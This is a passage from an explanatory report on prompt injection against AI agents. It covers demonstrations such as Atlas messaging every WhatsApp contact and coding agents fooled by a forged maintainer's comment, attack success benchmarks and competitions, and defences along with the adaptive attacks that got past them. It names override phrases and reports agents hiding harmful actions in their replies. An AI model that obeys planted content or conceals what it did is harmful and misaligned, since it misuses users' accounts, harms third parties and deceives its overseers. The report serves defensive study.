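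Researchers from the security company Zenity presented a later demonstration on Atlas at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, they asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. It opened the user's WhatsApp account, which was already logged in, and sent a message to every contact.

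The message also invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter, so the attack could spread. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that an assistant able to read and send messages could pass on an attack in this way. The Atlas version would spread only if contacts asked their own agents to follow the link or passed it on themselves, though a message from a friend is more persuasive than one from a stranger.

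The attack tricked the agent into misusing the WhatsApp account that its user had left open, a problem known as the "confused deputy". It didn't exploit a flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption. Neither WhatsApp nor the user's contacts had agreed to let an agent into the conversation.

In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account and added a delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from buying the tablet, but the researchers got the order placed through Amazon's own AI shopping assistant. Zenity found more than 20 security problems in products from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected of those it tested.

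Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It had already decided to discontinue Atlas on 9 August and offer a Chrome extension instead, so products of this type remain available.

Other companies have responded less fully to similar reports. In June 2026 the security company LayerX demonstrated an attack in which six AI browsers and plugins copied login credentials from a user's private code repository and sent them to an attacker. The credentials were a harmless test file. According to LayerX, as reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. The security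 firm Trail of Bits also found similar flaws, but its report *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

### Coding agents and a forged maintainer

Software projects on GitHub invite contributions from strangers. Users report problems in public discussions called issues, and programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests. A coding agent that helps with a public project has to read both.

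Choi and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that use false data in this setting. Both worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

In one attack, a developer asks her agent to apply the repair that a maintainer, someone in charge of the project, has recommended in an issue. Relying only on a maintainer's recommendation is a sensible precaution, since anyone can comment there. GitHub correctly records who wrote each comment, but the attacker writes a single comment that the model reads as two. The second appears to come from a maintainer and includes a command to run. If the developer approves the command, the attacker's code runs on her computer, where it may be able to use any files and passwords stored there.

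The other attack exploits the agent's record of its own work. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request and accept it if the code is safe. The agent first reads the attacker's description, and the model mistakes part of it for the result of a review step that the agent has not yet performed. The code in that false result is harmless, so the agent accepts the pull request without examining the real code. Anyone who later installs the project could run the attacker's code.

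These were demonstrations. The researchers reported them to the companies before submitting their paper, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems. A real attack could harm many people besides the developer who used the agent, because many other programs may depend on a popular project.

By default, all three agents ask for approval before running such commands, but the explanation they give with the request is based on the same false data. The developer reads that a maintainer recommended the command, or that the agent has reviewed the code and found it safe. She could discover the deception by checking the issue or pull request on GitHub herself, but she had delegated that work to the agent.

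## How often do attacks through content succeed?

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers attack agents inside simulated mailboxes, websites and code repositories. Published success rates range from 0% to more than 80%. Models differ, but much of that range comes from the strength of the attacker and what the researchers counted.

### How a test is built

A test scenario needs a legitimate task, a goal that the attacker wants the agent to carry out, and a place where the attacker can write. For example, the hotel's agent might be asked to summarise the morning's email, and the attacker might use the body of one message to try to make it forward the guest list to an outside address. The researchers run the agent and record separately whether it sent the guest list and whether it produced the summary.

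The attack score means little without the task score. An agent that stopped work at every email containing a request would never leak the list, but would be no use to the hotel. A less capable agent might also look secure only because it tries to obey the attacker and fails.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became a common framework for such tests. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used a stricter criterion for a competition among human attackers built on AgentDojo. The agent also had to complete the user's task, which gives the user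 less reason to suspect an attack.

Fixed collections of known attacks no longer distinguish well between leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Anthropic says much the same in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which it publishes the model's test results. Newer tests therefore use people or specially trained models to revise an attack after each failure. They also cover coding agents and agents that operate a screen, and some set longer tasks. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, for example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in high attack success rates.

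### What the percentage counts

Suppose testers attack the hotel's agent in ten scenarios, 100 times in each, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all ten successes came in the same scenario, and 100% if every scenario produced one.

A third measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p and the attempts are independent, this is

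1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, as a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan shows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. The model probably resisted nearly every attack in some scenarios, so more attempts there added little.

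Attackers can also repeat themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. An attacker whose failures alert the victim may not get 100 attempts.

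### The same model at 11% and at 81%

In an evaluation published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the simulated office tasks and holding back others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which the red teamers had not used to develop them. The first figure was therefore low as much because the attacks were old as because the model was robust.

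CAISI also added more damaging goals, and the agent frequently complied. These goals included running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

In a further test of five goals, attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each goal. If a goal had a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 93% of the time, so at least one of the five must have had a much lower chance than 10%. The average also combined very different harms. Downloading and running a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, had a high success rate. Stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that this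 outcome is serious enough to matter even at a low success rate.

### Two public competitions

Public competitions let far more people try to attack agents. The first of two large ones ran for a month in spring 2025 on a Gray Swan platform, with prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers targeted.

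Participants could attack by typing to the agent as its user or by planting text in material the agent would read. Planted text worked far more often, in 27.1% of sessions compared with 5.7% for typed attacks. A session can contain several attempts, so these rates can be higher than the success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Every attack had already worked on some model, so these rates apply to an attacker who starts with a good supply of proven attacks.

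The second competition dealt only with planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for tasks such as handling email or shopping, 15 coding agents and 8 agents that operate a screen. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

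To succeed in this competition, an attack normally had to make the agent cause the harm and not mention it in its final reply. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the reply. The organisers counted 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of all attempts. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

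Attackers succeeded against every model, but at very different rates. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate, and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that the organisers used to compare models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, but attackers still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-step attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. But the rates also leave out some harmful attacks, because an attack counted only if the agent's reply concealed it, and a hotel whose guest list is leaked is harmed even if the agent mentions the leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the concealment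 check.

The competition also showed that an attacker may need to know little about a particular model. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on a well-defended model and use them against weaker ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also identifies this as a main finding.

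### How much of the agent's input the attacker controls

In the second competition, the attacker had one fixed place to write in each scenario. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied the place. It tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, shopping at local businesses and travel booking, and let the attacker interfere at one of five points: the user's request, the surroundings the agent observes (such as a product description), the agent's stored memory, the results its tools return, or its standing instructions.

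Attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time on average, depending on the agent, but these averages combine attackers with very different powers. In the delivery tasks, text in the surroundings caused a violation only 11% of the time on average. Planted memories succeeded more than half the time against every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5. When the attacker could rewrite tool results, attacks on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three kinds of task. In one case, a forged result from the order-creation tool led an agent to place an order without asking the user.

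The 11% figure best matches an attack by a stranger who posts a product review. Rewriting a tool's results or the agent's standing instructions normally requires a break-in or a dishonest supplier, so the higher figures show how much damage could follow in those cases. An outsider may reach an agent's memory more easily, because agents save some of what they read. But Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the memory, while a stranger would first have to get the agent to save the right text.

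### The figures that developers publish

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes the attacker and gives the number of attempts and the effect of safeguards. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before it acts.

| Kind of agent | Attacker and attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker; 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
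| Operating a screen | Shade; 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Browser | Attacks by professional red teamers; 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | No successes |

The three kinds of agent were tested differently, so the rows don't rank them. Shade had practised on the coding scenarios with earlier models, but it worked directly on the screen scenarios. The safeguards also differed. The first two rows used probes, which inspect what the agent reads, while the browser test used auto mode, a stronger combination that also blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's Cowork product always has probes but may not have auto mode, so the risk for some of its users falls between the two browser results.

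The card has no separate figure for email, but it includes a broader test of 28 new scenarios across tool use, coding and screen operation, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, and the 15-attempt figure for Meta's Muse Spark was 16.5%.

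Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models did better than its rivals', which is a reason for caution. But it tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference would, if anything, have helped the rivals. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures and concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

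OpenAI's figures use other measures. The company trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it play against defending models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of planted text in developer tools and browsing. A reported failure rate of 0.05% is for GPT-Red's direct injections, so it is weak evidence about an agent reading a stranger's email. The Decoder also reports that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of injections succeeded.

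*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondary report on a small news site, gives later scores for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% for resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% for resistance to attacks through outside content. If the second figure counts single attempts, nearly three in 100 attacks through outside content succeed.

OpenAI's closest published test for email is in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The test covers connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and noted that this test used known attacks and produced a single score, with no figures for repeated attempts. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models, while Meta reported results on AgentDojo for its open models.

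Even figures for one model can be impossible to compare. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per scenario and counted only the attacks that the agent actually came across. With that test included, Claude Opus 4.5 has at least seven published attack success rates:

| Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Attempts in the 2026 competition |
| 35% | Scenarios in that competition with at least one success |
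| 2.5% | Selected successful attacks from that competition, replayed |
| 4.7% | Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt |
| 63% | Gray Swan's benchmark, at least one success in 100 attempts |
| 8.0% | Attacks encountered in the browser, without safeguards |
| 1.4% | Attacks encountered in the browser, with improved safeguards |

The attacker can also change from one system card to the next. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. The card for Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 7.03% in coding for the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be weaker, or Shade may have improved, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Results for one kind of agent are also a poor guide to another. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1%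 with safeguards.

### Are more capable models harder to attack?

Across developers, a model's capability is only weakly linked to its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was only −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Zou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

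Within one developer's range, the link between capability and resistance to attack is sometimes clearer. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. The next generation doesn't follow this pattern consistently. Claude Mythos 5 outscored Sonnet 5 on other tests in the Opus 5 card, but in the browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was safer than Sonnet 5 when the agents operated a screen.

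The evidence on OpenAI's recent progress conflicts as well. OpenAI says that on its hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. But in Anthropic's test of planted text, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts almost as often against Sol (20.0%) as against its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%). Both results could be right, because OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3, and a model may get much better at resisting the attacks it trained on without improving as much against others.

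Letting a model reason for longer has no consistent effect either. Extended thinking reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. In *Risky-Bench*, reasoning made all four models tested more likely to follow corrupted standing instructions. It had a smaller effect on attacks through the surroundings, and sometimes helped models resist them. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general capability, which fits these results. A hotel choosing an agent would learn more from a test of that model in a browser than from its score on science questions.

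### Attacks outside the tests

The tests measure how often an attack succeeds once an agent has read it. The risk to a user also depends on how often the user's agent encounters one, which none of these studies measures.

The risk depends heavily on the missing number, the share of items that contain an attack. Suppose the hotel's agent reads 200 emails and pages a day, and 1% of the attacks it encounters succeed. The hotel can expect a successful attack about every 14 years if one item in 10,000 contains an attack, but every 50 days if one in 100 does. Even at the lower rate, 100,000 such agents would together have about 20 successful attacks a day.

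There is some evidence of real attacks. OpenAI says the most effective ones have come to resemble social engineering, and PromptArmor says it models its benchmark on attack chains its threat researchers found in the real world. Neither statement includes a count of attacks per page or per mailbox. Cross attributes to IBM an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection, but the number of breaches can't be worked out from an average.

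The best-documented cases are researchers' demonstrations, like those on Slack and Atlas. Cross's article mentions another, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. These demonstrations don't show how often criminals use such methods.

A low number of reported victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a user who reads only the agent's reply may have no reason to report an attack. In the 2026 competition, the reply normally had to hide the attack to pass a check. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a harmful action, its reply passed about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5.

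Developers are better placed to find out. Anthropic's probes already scan what its agents read, so the company could count how often the probes flag a page or an email as an attack. That count would include false alarms and leave out attacks that the probes missed.

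## Can the model be made to resist hostile content?

Developers try to lower attack success rates by training the model on attacks, teaching it whose instructions take priority, screening what it reads and letting it reason for longer. All four methods have produced impressive test results, but many of those results have since failed to hold against stronger attackers.

### Training on attacks

Zaremba and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that adversarial training had produced the best results against attackers. This method minimises a model's average loss when an attacker picks the most damaging alteration of each input from a given set. In practice, an attacker, usually a program, searches for inputs that the current model handles badly, the developers adjust the model to handle them better, and the process repeats.

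For the hotel's agent, the input could be the documentation page, and the alteration could be an added sentence asking for the guest list. The correct response is still to repair the booking form, so training rewards the agent for doing that and ignoring the added sentence.

The repeated search takes a lot of computation, but Zaremba and colleagues see a more basic problem with the set T. With images, researchers can define T exactly, for instance as every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. With text, T includes anything a stranger could write that leaves the right response unchanged. People can often judge whether a sentence belongs in T, but nobody can search all the possibilities.

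Developers therefore train on a smaller set S of attacks they have found. The worst attack in S cannot be worse than the worst in T, so a model may resist everything in S and still fail against the first new attack. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to "whack-a-mole".

### Ranking instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank its instructions. They show it many examples in which a document or web page contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for following the request. In the same way, the model learns to put the developer's standing instructions above the user's.

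This training does not require a list of every possible attack, because the same rule applies to every planted order. But the model still has to recognise where each piece of text came from, and it can get this wrong when an outsider imitates the style of a user or the system.

Ranking also does little against text that contains no command, such as the false data in the forged maintainer's comment on GitHub. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) reports that planting false criteria for recognising spam misled a model more than 90% of the time, even after the researchers removed wording that sounded like a command.

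### Screening what the agent reads

A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it or before the agent's response takes effect. A company can add one without retraining the agent, and can replace the detector when new attacks appear.

The simplest filters block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises caution with these, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A trained detector generalises better, but it lacks information about the user's business, so it can miss an attack that reads like ordinary correspondence.

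A stricter detector catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose one in 10,000 items the hotel's agent reads contains an attack, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. The hotel would get about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and staff used to dismissing false alarms might well dismiss a real warning too.

### Does more reasoning help?

Zaremba and colleagues instead varied how much computation OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used to reason before answering. They did not train the models on the attacks they tested.

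In the experiment closest to an agent's work, the model received a factual question, such as the year a scientist won a prize, and a web page that contained the answer. The researchers had planted instructions in the page telling the model to reply only with "COMPROMISED". They varied the amount of reasoning and the number of planted instructions.

More planted instructions made the attack more likely to succeed, while more reasoning made it less likely. In most settings, the success rate fell to zero as the model reasoned more. In a longer test, where the model received a series of web results and the last one contained the attack, the success rate also came close to zero once the amount of reasoning passed a certain threshold.

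This result was encouraging, but an attack on a working agent would be harder to resist. In the test, the attacker wanted the model to put one odd word in an answer about a prize, where it had no place. The researchers didn't change the facts on the page, so they did not test whether reasoning protects against a false date. They also didn't try the web pages with their adaptive attacker, a program that revises its attack after every failure.

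In a test on arithmetic problems, the model was instructed to ignore everything inside a marked section, and the attacker filled that section with text meant to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. Longer reasoning again drove the attacker's success rate towards zero. When the model reasoned very little, a small increase in reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the more complicated requests.

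Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to fool at higher levels of reasoning, though the improvement was uneven. Forty people tried to make the model break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. They typed to the model as users, so the result is weak evidence about how it handles planted text.

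### Where longer reasoning did not help

More reasoning barely helped the models resist attacks when the rules were ambiguous. The researchers had an attacking program try to obtain information that could help someone do harm. It often succeeded within a few attempts by removing the obvious bad intent from the question, which made it unclear whether an answer broke the rules. The researchers attribute this result to a mismatch between the models' rules and the marking scheme, not to a failure of robustness.

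An agent's owner could face the same difficulty. If the hotel's rule is to share booking details with partners "where appropriate", an attacker can pose as a partner. The agent might not learn what the owner meant, however long it reasoned about the request.

Images were another weak point. The researchers tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures that others had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy rose with more reasoning, but the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

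Attackers can also plant text that gets the model to cut its reasoning short, which makes it easier to fool. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could cause these deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping". Raising the reasoning level still helps on average, but long reasoning in a particular case is not evidence that the model resisted an attack.

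The researchers list four conditions that a model needs to meet to respond more safely under attack:

1. It can separate its context into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions and higher-ranking instructions from lower ones.
2. Rules exist that state what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to particular cases, including unfamiliar ones that an attacker has devised.

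Their experiments concern only the fourth condition, and they don't claim to have fully met it. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but still needs a clear law. The right decision was clear in the web-page test, but when a message arrives in the hotel's inbox, it may be unclear whether Maria or a stranger is asking.

### What later studies found

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of the work on 12 smaller open-source models. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. Each test item contained a main instruction, some data and an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

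The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, in which they told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning helped the models apply that rule.

Wu and colleagues then looked at what the models wrote while reasoning. A longer chain of reasoning gives harmful text more chances to appear, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a chain of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful one about 10% of the time, and a chain of 16,000 about 80% of the time. When they counted planted material in the reasoning as a failure, one model's measured robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

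This matters most when the reasoning is visible and might reveal a secret. The researchers point out that it is less alarming for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. A model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning without carrying it out.

But some models can call tools while they reason, so a harmful step may take effect before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100% to about 87%. The evidence is preliminary, but agents work largely by calling tools, so this test may be a better guide to agents than tests that score only the final answer.

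McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning helped so little with images because extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles something in the model's training. A model that can't make sense of an altered picture would gain little from reasoning about it.

They compared three related image-reading models with low, medium and high amounts of adversarial training. To increase computation, they repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. Against a strong attacker with full access to the model, the repetition raised the number of steps needed for a successful attack from 25 to 63 on the model with the most adversarial training, but only from six to seven on the model with none.

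Step-by-step reasoning barely helped a much larger model that had no adversarial training. On the pictures made to fool Bard, it raised that model's accuracy only from 27% to 27.5%, but raised the accuracy of the most robust small model from 62% to 73%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* therefore recommends combining adversarial training with longer reasoning. The combination may have a drawback, because the most robust model was less accurate on unaltered pictures than the model without adversarial training. These experiments used images and mostly small models, so they don't show that a commercial agent reading email would gain as much.

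In Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking made attacks less successful in coding but more successful in the browser. This also suggests that longer reasoning is an unreliable defence by itself.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers included Nicholas Carlini, whose verdict on 9,000 papers Zaremba and colleagues had quoted. They argued that developers were testing their defences against old attacks or weak attackers. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one and using automated search, models trained to attack, and people.

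| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Marks off parts of the prompt, repeats the user's request or adds protective text | Above 95% on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% on RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to resist a collection of attacks | 96% on MetaSecAlign; 100% on StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Detectors | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% on Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% on PIGuard |
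| Hidden checks | Test whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% on MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The attack success rates originally published for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2%, on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The tests used different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers were also mainly meant to stop users from misusing a model.

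The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. The attackers got past this check with text that caused the harmful call only in the original run. They succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence and 95% when they knew how it worked.

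People were the most effective attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a determined person.

These attackers had unusual advantages. The researchers allowed them a great deal of computing power, and the automated search could see how confident a detector was in its verdicts. The study tested whether each defence could fail, but it didn't measure how much effort a real criminal would need. The researchers say detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

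They also think better training could help. In their view, training on a fixed collection of attacks fails, but training against an attacker that keeps adapting to the model has produced real robustness to the kinds of attack it covers. This method requires a developer to run a strong attacker of its own.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI described such an attacker in December 2025, when it updated the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many attacks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Before settling on an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator that shows how the Atlas agent would respond, then revise and retry several times.

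The simulator also returns the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The company hopes this access and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

In OpenAI's main example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

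After the update, the agent detected the planted email and warned the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. This shows OpenAI had fixed a known attack, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably decreased overall. Zenity reported its own attacks on Atlas to OpenAI the following month, though it may have found them before the update.

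OpenAI has since published figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red, and for the models trained against it. But outsiders can train attackers too. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small open model against progressively more robust targets. They tested it on 560 cases in shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, against two versions of GPT-5.6 set to medium reasoning. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and in 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra.

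Two earlier automated methods had scored 0% against both models. In those runs the attacker never succeeded during training, so it had nothing to learn from. A developer who used only those methods could have concluded that the models were secure.

The attacker trained on Terra also succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in the attacker's training. Current models also fail in less specialised tests. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a language model judged 19.6% of attack runs successful on average.

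### Will anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that we can hope only to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks. He warned buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

Neither statement is a proof, and a model of a different design might separate instructions from data. Even then, OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests that some of the difficulty would remain, since people can tell information from instructions and still fall for fraud. The lower rates published in 2026 have not settled the question, and Schneier on Security still describes general prevention as impossible.

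Defenses can greatly reduce the harm from hostile content even if they don't stop every attack. Suppose 100,000 agents read a malicious page. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has 10,000 victims. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% reduces that to 100, which prevents 99% of the harm.

Lower success rates can also make attacks take more effort, which is OpenAI's main argument for continuing. If the rate falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of ten. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so a company that logs failed tool calls might notice them early.

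That protection is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone with an account for the same product can test an attack privately and send the victim only the version that works. Yin and colleagues needed only to send text to the models they attacked and see the responses. A low average rate therefore protects the hotel better against a page aimed at everyone than against a person who has studied its agent.

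Whether a lower success rate is low enough also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. The hotel may accept one in 1,000 if the worst outcome is an unwanted restaurant booking, but the same rate may be far too high if a single attack could publish every guest's passport details. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

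## How can a system limit the damage when its agent is wrong or deceived?

A company that can't prevent every failure can still limit the damage from each one. If the hotel's agent has no access to guests' passport details, it can't publish them, whether by mistake or because an attacker tricked it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other organisations, bases its approach on this idea. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

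### Treating the agent's actions as proposals

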